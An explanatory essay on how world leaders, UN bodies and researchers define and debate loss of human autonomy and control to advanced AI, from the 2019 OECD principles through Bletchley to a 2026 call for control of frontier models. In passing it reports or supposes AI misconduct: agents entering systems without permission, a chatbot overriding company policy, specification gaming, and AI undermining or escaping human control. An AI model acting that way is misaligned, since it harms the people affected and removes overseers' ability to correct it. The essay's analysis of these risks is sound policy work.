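# Threats to human independence from advanced AI, as world leaders discuss them

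## What human autonomy, independence and control mean in this debate

Heads of state and government, UN officials and popes have warned that humans could lose control of decisions, and eventually of the future, to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some approach the subject through human rights, some through arms control or computer science, and some because they are uneasy about depending on foreign technology. They all talk about autonomy, independence and control, but they do not all fear the same thing.

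In September 2026, for example, 22 political leaders, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Spain and Singapore, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Explaining his support, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He left out "direction", perhaps by chance, but choosing what a system is for (direction) is a different job from watching what it does (oversight), and different people often do the two.

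The signatories did not define autonomy, independence or control, or say which humans they meant. A company's engineers can have firm control of an AI system while the people who use it, or a country that rents it from abroad, have no say over it. Human control or independence can mean at least five different things.

### Five meanings

Personal autonomy is a person's ability to form their own judgements and act on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly describes it as people's ability to make informed choices and carry them out. In everyday life, someone might ask a chatbot what to eat and how to spend their money, and later which career to follow and whether to stay in a relationship. If they stop weighing such questions themselves, they lose independence to the company that shapes the chatbot's answers.

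People can hand over a task without losing autonomy. A driver who follows a navigation app but would notice a wrong turn has given up very little. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of what happens when people treat chatbots as human, treats autonomy as lost when the user loses "evaluative control", the ability to judge the result. Whether that has happened depends on how the division of mental work affects the user over time, so a single conversation is rarely enough to tell.

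Human control of a system is people's ability to direct, correct and stop it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, sets a fairly demanding standard, under which people supervise the application whenever it is running and can switch off all or part of it. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, reproduces an example of a small failure from the software company Salesforce, in which an automated assistant sends customers emails that the sales manager has neither read nor approved. The manager no longer decides what customers are sent, though she can presumably turn the assistant off and apologise to them.

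Humanity's collective influence over its future is harder to picture, because no single person has it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats it as people's practical ability, through their institutions, to shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. As conceptual shorthand rather than a measurement, the paper writes this as a quantity $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no meaningful agency at time $t$ and 1 means strong human influence. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost this influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence on AI, or a temporary interruption of control, is not enough.

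A town council might use one AI tool to rank housing applications, while the residents' association uses another to write its objections and the ombudsman uses a third to sort complaints, each for a sensible reason. Some years later, nobody in the town may be able to explain why the housing rules are as they are, or know whom to ask to change them. Researchers call this process "gradual disempowerment" when it happens slowly and on a large scale. The public as a whole loses control, but it is less clear who gains it. It may be the AI systems, the companies that own them, or nobody.

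Human decision over the use of force means that a person decides whether to attack a target or go to war. A guard at a checkpoint who sees a car failing to slow down may notice a child in the back seat and hold fire. If a machine makes that choice, the guard and his commander no longer decide, and the people in the car lose the chance to be judged by another human being. Having a person sign off at the end may not restore much of this, because a commander who has seconds to approve a machine's recommendation, and no other information, decides only formally.

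National independence in AI is a country's ability to choose, run and govern AI without relying on foreign companies or states. Suppose a small country's hospitals schedule operations with a model that runs in another country's data centres. The supplier can raise the price or withdraw the service, and the supplier's government can order it to stop providing the service. The country loses independence to a company or another state, even if the model works exactly as its owners want. The signatories of the September call touched on this problem when they asked that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.

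Human control, national independence and personal autonomy can conflict. If a foreign government can switch off an AI system, humans have more control over the system, but the other countries that use it are less independent. A government that builds and fully controls its own AI may use it to watch and steer its citizens, reducing their personal autonomy. A promise to keep AI under human control therefore doesn't specify who will have that control or what it will cover.

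### How the published definitions differ

Researchers have tried to define these terms more exactly than politicians have, but they haven't agreed on the definitions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' reasons. One of the 24 risks is "loss of human agency and autonomy", a phrase from *The AI risk repository* (2024), which Slattery and colleagues compiled from earlier lists of AI risks.

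Under the definition, harm can arise when people delegate key decisions to AI, or when AI systems make decisions that diminish human control and autonomy. People may then feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled". A feeling can therefore count as a result. The definition is mostly about individuals, although the repository's longer description also mentions organisations that hand control to AI to cut costs or keep up with competitors. It treats delegation as a route to harm regardless of whether the person can take the decision back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* takes the opposite view, because people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and the authority they have granted.

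The definitions of two other risks on the same list, false information and overreliance on AI, also mention personal autonomy. None of the 24 risks is loss of control as such. The closest is AI that acts in conflict with human goals or values, and concentration of power is listed separately. We therefore cannot infer from an expert's answer about "loss of human agency and autonomy" how likely that expert thinks AI is to escape human control.

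The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" in a narrower sense, for scenarios in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This excludes a runaway program that engineers can shut down within the hour, because they can regain control. It also excludes a model that criminals steal and direct themselves, because the criminals control it. In February 2026 the report's experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss-of-control scenarios but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.

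The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and don't oversee them properly, either because the systems are too opaque, complex or fast or because people have too little incentive to try. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, whether or not anyone designed or instructed them to. Most research has focused on active loss of control that nobody intended, which is also the kind the public knows from films. A minister's worry that officials rubber-stamp an algorithm's output concerns an early stage of passive loss of control.

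Neither edition's definition explains what control itself is, and in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize most writing on the subject for the same omission. They define being in control as being able to "set plausibly attainable goals" and "reliably achieve" them, provided that the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does, and nobody who hopes to win an honest lottery controls the draw. A farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry, so power over the fields alone is not enough.

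Chin and colleagues list four things that anyone in control needs:

- They must be able to set goals and change them later.
- They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the authors call requisite variety, a term from cybernetics.
- The goals of the parts, such as a company's departments or its software, must fit the goals of the whole well enough.

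The list applies to individuals, to organised groups such as companies or governments, and to humanity as a whole. One can lose control while another keeps it, and control can fail at a low level without failing at a higher one.

This account separates control *of an AI system* from control *of what people care about*, such as a reliable food supply. Most of the literature assumes that losing the first means losing the second. Chin and colleagues point out that people can also lose the second without any AI gaining control. For example, if litigants flood the courts with fake evidence they made with AI, judges become less able to do justice.

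One of the paper's cases, an airline chatbot that grants discounts against company policy, shows how much the definitions differ. Chin and colleagues consider this a partial loss of control, because the chatbot's behaviour no longer fits the company's goals. Under the Safety Report's definition, the airline has not lost control, because it can switch the chatbot off. On the Delphi study's list, the episode would probably count as a failure to perform reliably rather than a threat to anyone's agency.

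Under the wide definition, as its authors accept, loss of control already exists and has existed for a long time. This makes the definition useful for thinking about how institutions weaken, but less useful to a government that wants to know when to sound an alarm. The narrow definition seems better suited to warnings about frontier models because it identifies an event that governments could try to prevent.

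Some scholars question the idea of human control. Chin and colleagues cite Lee (2021), who argues that humans never had control and so cannot lose it, and Nyholm (2022), who observes that control over others is not always good, as in slavery. Watson and Brezovec (2025) hold that outsiders can only disturb a complex social system, never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that by control they mean steering a system through incentives and constraints, which is imperfect but gets results. This last dispute seems to be mostly about the definition of control. Nyholm's point is more substantive, and would matter a good deal if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own.

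### Autonomous machines and autonomous people

The word "autonomous" can also confuse because it means different things for people and machines. An autonomous person forms judgements that are really theirs, while a machine is called autonomous if it works for long stretches without human input, whether or not it has judgements or values. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* uses both senses in one sentence when it warns of conflict between the autonomy of the application and the autonomy of its users. IBM's AI ethics board similarly writes, in a passage quoted in *Unmitigated?*, that the "autonomous nature" of AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser) could affect people's ability to think critically and act independently.

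Speakers often switch between the two senses of autonomy, going from autonomous weapons to threats to human autonomy as if the second followed from the first. Machine autonomy does sometimes threaten human autonomy, because an agent that acts by itself leaves people less time to step in before something goes wrong. But it can also increase human autonomy, as when a self-driving car takes a blind passenger to work.

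The military uses "control" in another sense. Chin and colleagues quote a definition of control as the authority that a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. A diplomat who speaks of human control over weapons may mean this chain of command, or a soldier's ability to call off a particular strike. An army can keep the chain of command intact while taking that ability away from the soldier.

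### The forums and their powers

Leaders voice these concerns in several international forums, which differ in membership and still more in power.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it can do about AI | Do its texts bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 member states, with one vote each | Pass resolutions, set up expert bodies, start treaty negotiations | Resolutions on AI only recommend; a treaty binds the states that ratify it |
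| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent members with a veto | Hold debates; order measures against a threat to international peace | Yes, its decisions bind all UN members |
| UN Human Rights Council | 47 states that the General Assembly elects | Pass resolutions, appoint independent experts, review countries' records | No, though the human rights treaties it invokes bind their parties |
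| G7 | Seven large industrial democracies, with the EU | Agree joint positions and voluntary codes | No |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Agree declarations by consensus | No |
| AI summits, from Bletchley Park in 2023 | Governments that the host invites, with companies and researchers | Issue declarations and collect company pledges | No |

A declaration without legal force can still matter, because diplomats copy its wording into later agreements and voters can ask a government why it broke its word. But a company that ignores a G7 code or a summit pledge breaks no international law. Binding rules for companies come from national parliaments and from the European Union, whose AI Act applies to firms that sell there.

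The September call is not binding either. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no UN agency or mandatory testing regime, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Russia was also not a signatory when the call was launched. The call therefore began without the support of any of the five states that can veto Security Council decisions. The Security Council is the only forum in the table that can impose obligations on countries without their agreement.

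## From ethical principle to the Bletchley summit, 2019 to 2023

The first international texts on AI and human autonomy came from bodies that could only make recommendations. Between 2019 and 2021, experts advising the European Commission, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G20 and UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) listed human autonomy among the values that AI should respect. They seem to have been concerned with individuals, such as a job applicant rejected by a machine without explanation. In 2023 politicians began to talk about humanity losing control of AI altogether. That November, 28 countries and the EU included a cautious version of this concern in a declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in England.

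### Autonomy as a principle

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published draft guidelines in December 2018 and delivered a revised text the following March, after consulting interested groups and member states, according to the Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). An extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination* (2019) lists "respect for human autonomy" as the group's first ethical principle, followed by prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability", which roughly means that people should be able to find out why a system reached its result.

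The group also set seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* summarises. One of them, "human agency and oversight", covers both personal autonomy and human control. AI systems should leave people able to make informed decisions, and somebody should supervise the systems. A system can be under human control without protecting personal autonomy, as when a shopping app's supervisors make sure that it manipulates customers as planned.

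The guidelines were not legally binding. For this reason, the digital rights group Access Now, which supported their aims, stressed in *Laying down the law on AI* that they could be only a first step. One of its policy managers had sat on the expert group. The EU first made human oversight a legal requirement for some systems in the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021.

Six weeks after the guidelines, on 22 May 2019, ministers from mostly wealthy democracies adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first AI standard agreed between governments. The original wording asked those who deploy or operate AI to respect human rights and democratic values, including "freedom, dignity and autonomy", and to build in safeguards such as "capacity for human determination". Ministers did not define that last phrase, which presumably means that a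 person can make the final decision or overturn the machine's. The safeguards only have to suit the context and the state of the art, so a company can easily argue that its product doesn't need them.

A less quoted principle in the same text may do more for individuals. Under it, people harmed by an AI system's decision should be able to challenge it, using plain information about the factors and logic behind the decision. A job applicant can act on this more easily than on a company's general assurance that it respects people's autonomy.

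OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but the OECD describes them as a political commitment and expects adhering countries to "do their best to implement them". In June 2019, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text. This brought in China, Russia and India, which are not OECD members, but added no legal duty. The OECD used the word "welcomed" in its background note, but wrote in a later report (2024) that the leaders endorsed the principles, which sounds firmer.

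UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) has far more supporters. UNESCO counts all 193 of its member states as having adopted it. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had no vote because it was not then a member. It attended the drafting meeting only as an observer, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021).

UNESCO's members looked further ahead than the OECD's ministers. They wrote that, in the long term, AI could "challenge humans' special sense of experience and agency", with consequences for people's autonomy, worth and dignity. They also wanted to respect some people's wish not to take part in every technological development, something few later texts mention. Under the Recommendation, life-and-death decisions should not pass to AI systems, and oversight extends beyond individual supervisors to the public.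 But states are to apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures they find necessary.

UNESCO's members accepted that people would sometimes hand control to AI because it works better, but held that humans would still decide when to do so, and only in limited contexts. All the texts of these years more or less assume that people already have control and might give away too much of it, through carelessness or to save money. They contain little about what to do if people wanted control back and could not get it.

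### In the loop, on the loop and in command

The EU experts named three ways for people to oversee an AI system: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command.

If a human is in the loop, a bank's software flags a suspicious payment but blocks it only if an employee decides to. If she is on the loop, the software blocks payments by itself while she monitors it. If it starts to block everyone who buys petrol in Portugal, she releases the payments and corrects or stops the system. Humans in command are usually more senior. They decide whether the bank should use the software at all, for which payments and with what exceptions. They might exempt pharmacies, or conclude that the software annoys more customers than it protects and go back to telephoning them.

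Keeping a human in the loop is probably the safest arrangement for rare and serious decisions. But an employee with 400 alerts to clear before lunch may approve whatever the software suggests. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An employee on the loop can deal with far more payments, but she notices a mistake only after some customers have had payments refused at a till. The managers in command may never look at a payment, but only they choose what the system is for. A bank can use all three forms at once, and a large bank probably should.

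They all leave the bank in control of its software and give the customer none. A customer whose card is blocked depends on something like the OECD's principle that people can challenge a decision. All of them also rely on people being able to intervene in the software. The employee can stop the system because it does not hide payments from her or keep running somewhere else after she switches it off. This is plainly true of a fraud filter, but the leaders who spoke about AI in 2023 were less sure that it would be true of future systems.

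### How extinction entered official speeches

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among the signatories the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several professors from Chinese universities and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, also signed, but leaders from Meta did not.

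So many people could sign partly because the sentence leaves out how AI might cause extinction, how likely this is and what governments should do. It also does not mention loss of control, which is a separate danger from extinction. Terrorists could kill everyone with a virus designed by an AI that did exactly what they asked, and people could permanently lose control of AI but survive. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, listed "disempowerment" among the immediate risks, beside malicious use and misinformation, and treated the threat to human existence as a future one.

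The signatures showed that many of the people who understood the technology best took the danger seriously, which many politicians had not known. They are weaker evidence of how great the danger is, because signatories did not have to give a reason or a probability.

The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI seven weeks later, on 18 July, with the United Kingdom presiding. According to the verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), Secretary-General António Guterres told members that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He supported calls for a new UN body to help govern AI, inspired by the organisations for nuclear energy, civil aviation and climate science. He thought this would be difficult because powerful models were already public, software can cross borders almost without trace, and private companies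 led the field to an extent with few parallels in other strategic technologies.

Several speakers feared a gradual loss of control, but they differed on who would gain it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was mainly worried about companies, including his own. He asked the Council to think of AI as labour that companies can sell at the speed of a computer, and that keeps getting cheaper and more capable. He argued that whoever sells a substitute for human work will gain political influence, and that only a few firms can currently build one. He also said that developers did not understand their own systems, and compared their work to "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". To address both problems, he wanted governments to learn to test AI so that they would not have to rely on what the companies told them.

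Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was more worried about AI itself. He did not think existing systems were truly intelligent, so he did not want anyone to trust them with decisions. He still saw a risk of human extinction from both near-term and long-term AI, because people had found no protection against systems that exploit human weaknesses. He said that nobody had given superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "any practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and that finding a solution might take decades.

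Japan's deputy foreign minister was more confident, saying that "human beings can and should control AI to enhance human potential." Mozambique's representative told the Council that some models already exceeded their creators' understanding and control. He wanted an intergovernmental treaty, but only if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. The United Arab Emirates asked for common rules "before it is too late," but also warned that overregulation could hold back emerging countries.

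China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called AI a double-edged sword whose effects depend on how people use and regulate it, and supported a central role for the UN. He also said it must not become a "runaway horse", according to the South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*. That image suggests people losing control of AI, whereas the United States warned against governments using AI to control and repress their citizens. The Council meeting was only a discussion.

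In September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read the extinction warning in full to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. She called for minimum global standards and a global scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments.

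Most of her programme had little to do with extinction. She urged Parliament and the member states to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the warning, and she offered AI start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers. Earlier in the speech she had described access to key technologies as a matter of European sovereignty and had asked for money to invest in them, including AI. She was worried both that nobody would control the machines and that only foreigners would. More European computing power helps with the second problem but could conceivably make the first a little worse.

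### Sunak's speech before the summit

Six weeks later, on 26 October, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, went further and described how the catastrophe might happen. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), given at the Royal Society a week before the summit, he said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that terrorists and criminals could exploit it. He said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", "humanity could lose control of AI completely" through superintelligence. He too quoted the extinction statement.

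He qualified this by saying that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk at present, and that some experts believed it would never materialise. He argued that leaders still had a responsibility to act, even though the risk was uncertain and unlikely, because the consequences would be incredibly serious and many of the biggest developers said the danger was real.

This argument for insurance is familiar and seems sound, but it leaves open how much a government should do to prepare. In July, Mozambique's representative had wanted to see credible evidence before starting on a treaty. Sunak thought that government should prepare first, because much of the relevant evidence would have to come from tests that nobody outside the companies was yet running.

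Sunak's preparations were fairly modest. He declined to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, on top of £100 million that Britain had already put into a taskforce, so that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework". The institute would depend on access that companies had granted voluntarily, and Sunak did not propose giving it the power to block a release.

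Sunak wanted the summit to produce the first international statement about the nature of AI's risks and a global expert panel, modelled on the IPCC, to publish a "State of AI Science" report. He defended inviting China by arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

### What the Bletchley Declaration contains

He got his statement on 1 November. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. The countries include the United States, China, most of the large European economies, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. New Zealand joined a year later. Russia was the only permanent member of the Security Council missing from the list, whereas none of the five had joined the Finnish-led call of September 2026 when it began.

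Instead of repeating Sunak's phrase "lose control of AI completely", governments wrote in the declaration that substantial risks may come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people actually want. If a hospital tells a system to shorten its waiting list and the system deletes patients from the list, it has followed the instruction but missed the intent. The declaration attributes these risks partly to a lack of full understanding of what the most advanced models can do, a point Clark had also made in July.

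Governments wrote that the most significant capabilities of these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. In all three areas, people can do great damage with AI that obeys them. The declaration gives no example of a system escaping control and does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence".

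The word "control" appears only twice in the Bletchley Declaration, undefined both times. The phrase "issues of control" could cover anything from the end of human influence to an airline chatbot that gives discounts against company policy. It is also unclear whose intent counts as human intent. If a police ministry's intent is enough, a surveillance system that does everything the ministry asks would count as aligned.

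The word "autonomy", which had been in the OECD's text, is absent too, although the declaration repeats the older vocabulary of "human-centric" AI and "appropriate human oversight". Its concern about control is whether AI follows human intent, which is a narrower standard than autonomy. Someone who asks a chatbot to make every decision for them, and is happy with the results, gets what they intended. The same can be true of everyone in a town undergoing gradual disempowerment. If every system follows its instructions, the control problem described in the declaration does not arise, even though people may be losing their independence.

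The text is also vague about which models it covers. It counts some specialised models as frontier AI alongside general-purpose ones, provided they match or exceed "today's most advanced models". This standard rises whenever companies release something better, which is sensible in a fast-changing field, but the definition sets no level of ability at which a company would have to stop or a government would have to step in.

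The declaration also acknowledges other harms. It names housing, employment, education, health and justice among the areas where AI already affects people, and lists human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy among the matters that need to be addressed. "All of these issues are critically important", governments wrote. However, the declaration's programme of work covers only frontier AI and leaves everyday harms to existing bodies. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, objected in London during the summit that harms people were already suffering deserved as much attention.

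Under that modest programme, governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop policies in their own countries, including tests and more public-sector expertise. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous abilities. They also agreed to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024. Sunak obtained his scientific report through a separate agreement at the summit, not through the declaration, and it became the International AI Safety Report.

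### How China and the United States could agree

The text suggests several reasons why both governments could accept it, the most obvious being that it required very little of them. It created no legal duty, no inspections and no body with authority over either country. The declaration refers twice to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", once about how countries classify risks and once about how their policies may differ. Beijing and Washington could each keep their own rules and describe them as an implementation of Bletchley.

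Each country could also find language it liked. The repeated references to existing international forums and the passages on helping developing countries build AI capacity fit the position Zhang had taken at the Security Council. The United States, home to the world's leading AI companies, could be comfortable with a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. Both countries had already accepted general principles on human-centred AI through the G20.

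The declaration mostly omits the subjects on which they disagreed. It contains nothing on military AI or state surveillance, even though the United States had raised repression in July. It covers fears that rival governments can share without trusting each other. Neither wants terrorists to have biological weapons, and neither gains if a model does something its own developers did not intend. Both could accept the phrase "human intent" because it did not specify whose intent was meant.

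Fewer governments took part when the summit turned to practical measures. On the second day, ten governments and the EU joined companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in producing a statement on testing, published as the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement in May. China had agreed that frontier AI could be catastrophic, but it was not part of this arrangement for governments and companies to work together on testing models.

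### The OECD revises its principles

The OECD's 2019 AI principles defined an AI system as one that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives". On 8 November 2023, six days after the Bletchley summit, OECD members replaced this with "explicit or implicit objectives", so the definition no longer assumes that a person has set the goal. An OECD committee had approved the draft in October, so the change was not a response to the summit. The OECD presents it as a technical clarification.

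In May 2024 the OECD strengthened its Recommendation, though the text is still not binding. The revision replaced "capacity for human determination" with "capacity for human agency and oversight". Ministers also added a clause on AI systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour", under which mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate, so that people can override, repair or shut down such systems safely. The 2019 version had asked companies to leave room for a human decision, and the revision also aimed to ensure that the decision would take effect.

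## How loss of human control is told apart from near-term harms, 2023 to 2026

On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Declaration came out, Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London about people AI was already harming. She described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "Is that not existential for him?" (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and about the family of a young father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition.

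Harris used "existential" for a harm that wrecks one person's life, but most people in the debate use it for something larger. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues suggest keeping it mainly for human extinction, though they note that philosophers also apply it to a permanent collapse of civilisation or an irreversible dystopia. Harris also said the larger threats "demand global action", and in the same speech she announced a US institute to test AI models. She wanted "AI safety" to cover the "full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity down to threats to individuals.

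Her two examples of threats to humanity were cyberattacks and biological weapons, and in both, people use AI against other people. She did not mention AI escaping human control. She therefore distinguished catastrophes from everyday harms, rather than AI that people control from AI that they don't. Many later speakers have treated these two distinctions as the same.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present victims

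Other critics went further than Harris and argued that warnings about the future make things worse for people suffering now. Swoboda and colleagues cite, among other examples, a 2023 *Nature* editorial, which said that doomsday stories encourage an AI race between nations and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the discussion. They also cite the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who called the warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI.

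Swoboda and colleagues turn these complaints into an explicit argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy debates, in which they argue for regulating themselves.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders direct their legislative proposals at future developments.

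The other premise is that, if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.

The argument is most persuasive when applied to officials' time. If a ministry has a dozen AI specialists, asking them to study superintelligence leaves them less time to audit the software that decides housing benefit. The people whose benefit that software cuts are rarely invited to summits. A company can also promise to prevent a disaster in 2035 at little expense, whereas a rule against wrongful benefit cuts might cost it money next year.

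Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the causal claims. One member of the group works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and probably for much of the worry. More money could also pay for work on both present and future harms.

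Some critics still claim in 2026 that the warnings serve the industry. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings would be terrible marketing, because they invite pauses and slowdowns just as the companies need growth to justify their valuations. That seems right about the warnings of 2026 but is less convincing about those of 2023, when executives could sign a sentence about extinction with little risk that anyone would stop them from releasing a product.

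Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed people different accounts of AI's dangers and measured their concern. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. People who read dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about current problems. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

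Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that extinction messages have not mobilised the public for long, whereas concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, fear of catastrophe is probably not distracting people from nearer harms.

But neither study shows how governments spend their time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The International AI Safety Report offers at least one sign of a shift. Its first edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) left these out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI, and said they wanted to complement bodies with a wider remit, such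 as the UN Scientific Panel. This division of labour is reasonable if another body covers the omitted harms with comparable money and access to ministers, but otherwise the critics have a point.

### Why waiting for harm may be too late

The case for acting early rests on harms that people cannot undo. Governments usually learn about safety from accidents. When a plane crashes, investigators find the faulty part and airlines replace it in every other plane. This works, though only after people have died, because there are other planes and people to fix them. If humanity permanently lost control of AI, nobody could apply the lesson, so a government that waited for conclusive proof would get it too late to use it.

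Bengio and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem as the "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives, so governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected.

An obvious weakness of the argument for acting early is that people can make it about any disaster they can imagine. A government cannot prepare for all of them, so it needs some evidence that this one could happen. That evidence can be indirect, such as laboratory tests or small incidents.

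Helping the man who lost his health plan is also compatible with preparing for loss of control. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. The two sides compete for limited budgets, staff and time on the agenda, but they can agree on what is dangerous.

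### Five tests and five cases

People tend to distinguish near-term harms from loss of control by some mixture of five tests: when the harm comes, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people it reaches, whether a person or the system is the immediate cause, and what evidence exists. These tests often give different results for the same danger.

| Case | When does the harm come? | Can people reverse it? | How many does it reach? | What is the immediate cause? | What evidence exists? |
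|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An algorithm wrongly cuts a benefit | Now | The money, yes; an eviction or missed treatment, often not | One household at a time, but one fault can hit thousands | The system's error, which officials fail to catch | Documented cases |
| A user becomes dependent on a companion chatbot | Now, building up over months | Often, perhaps; long-term effects are unknown | Probably a small share of tens of millions of users | The user's habits and the company's design together | Bengio and colleagues call it early and mixed |
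| An AI agent enters a real system without permission | Now; companies disclosed several cases in 2026 | Mostly; owners can repair the system but not recall stolen data | The system's owners and users, so far | The agent, while carrying out a task that people set | Company disclosures and outside investigations |
| A weapon chooses its own target | Possible with existing technology | Not for the dead | Those near the target, or far more if a war follows | The weapon, after people send it out | Little that outsiders can confirm |
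| An economy no longer needs human labour | Years or decades from now, if ever | Hard, once workers have lost their bargaining power | Nearly everyone who lives by working | Many separate decisions by employers and governments | Mostly theory and forecasts |

People most often use timing to tell loss of control from near-term harms, but it is probably the least reliable test. An AI agent breaking into another company's computers was a future risk in 2023 and a present one in 2026, although the kind of danger had not changed. Dependence and job loss come on gradually, so their start is hard to date.

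Whether people can reverse a harm depends on whose harm it is. A welfare office that repays a benefit can close the file, but the family may already have lost its flat. For the family, that loss is as permanent as anything in the table, which is roughly Harris's point. The family can still complain to a court, a newspaper or the next government, but after a permanent loss of control, humanity would have nobody to complain to and no office left to correct the mistake.

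Counting victims helps to rank harms but not to identify loss of control. AI-assisted fraud can reach far more people than an agent that breaks into one company, even though the fraudsters' software does what they want.

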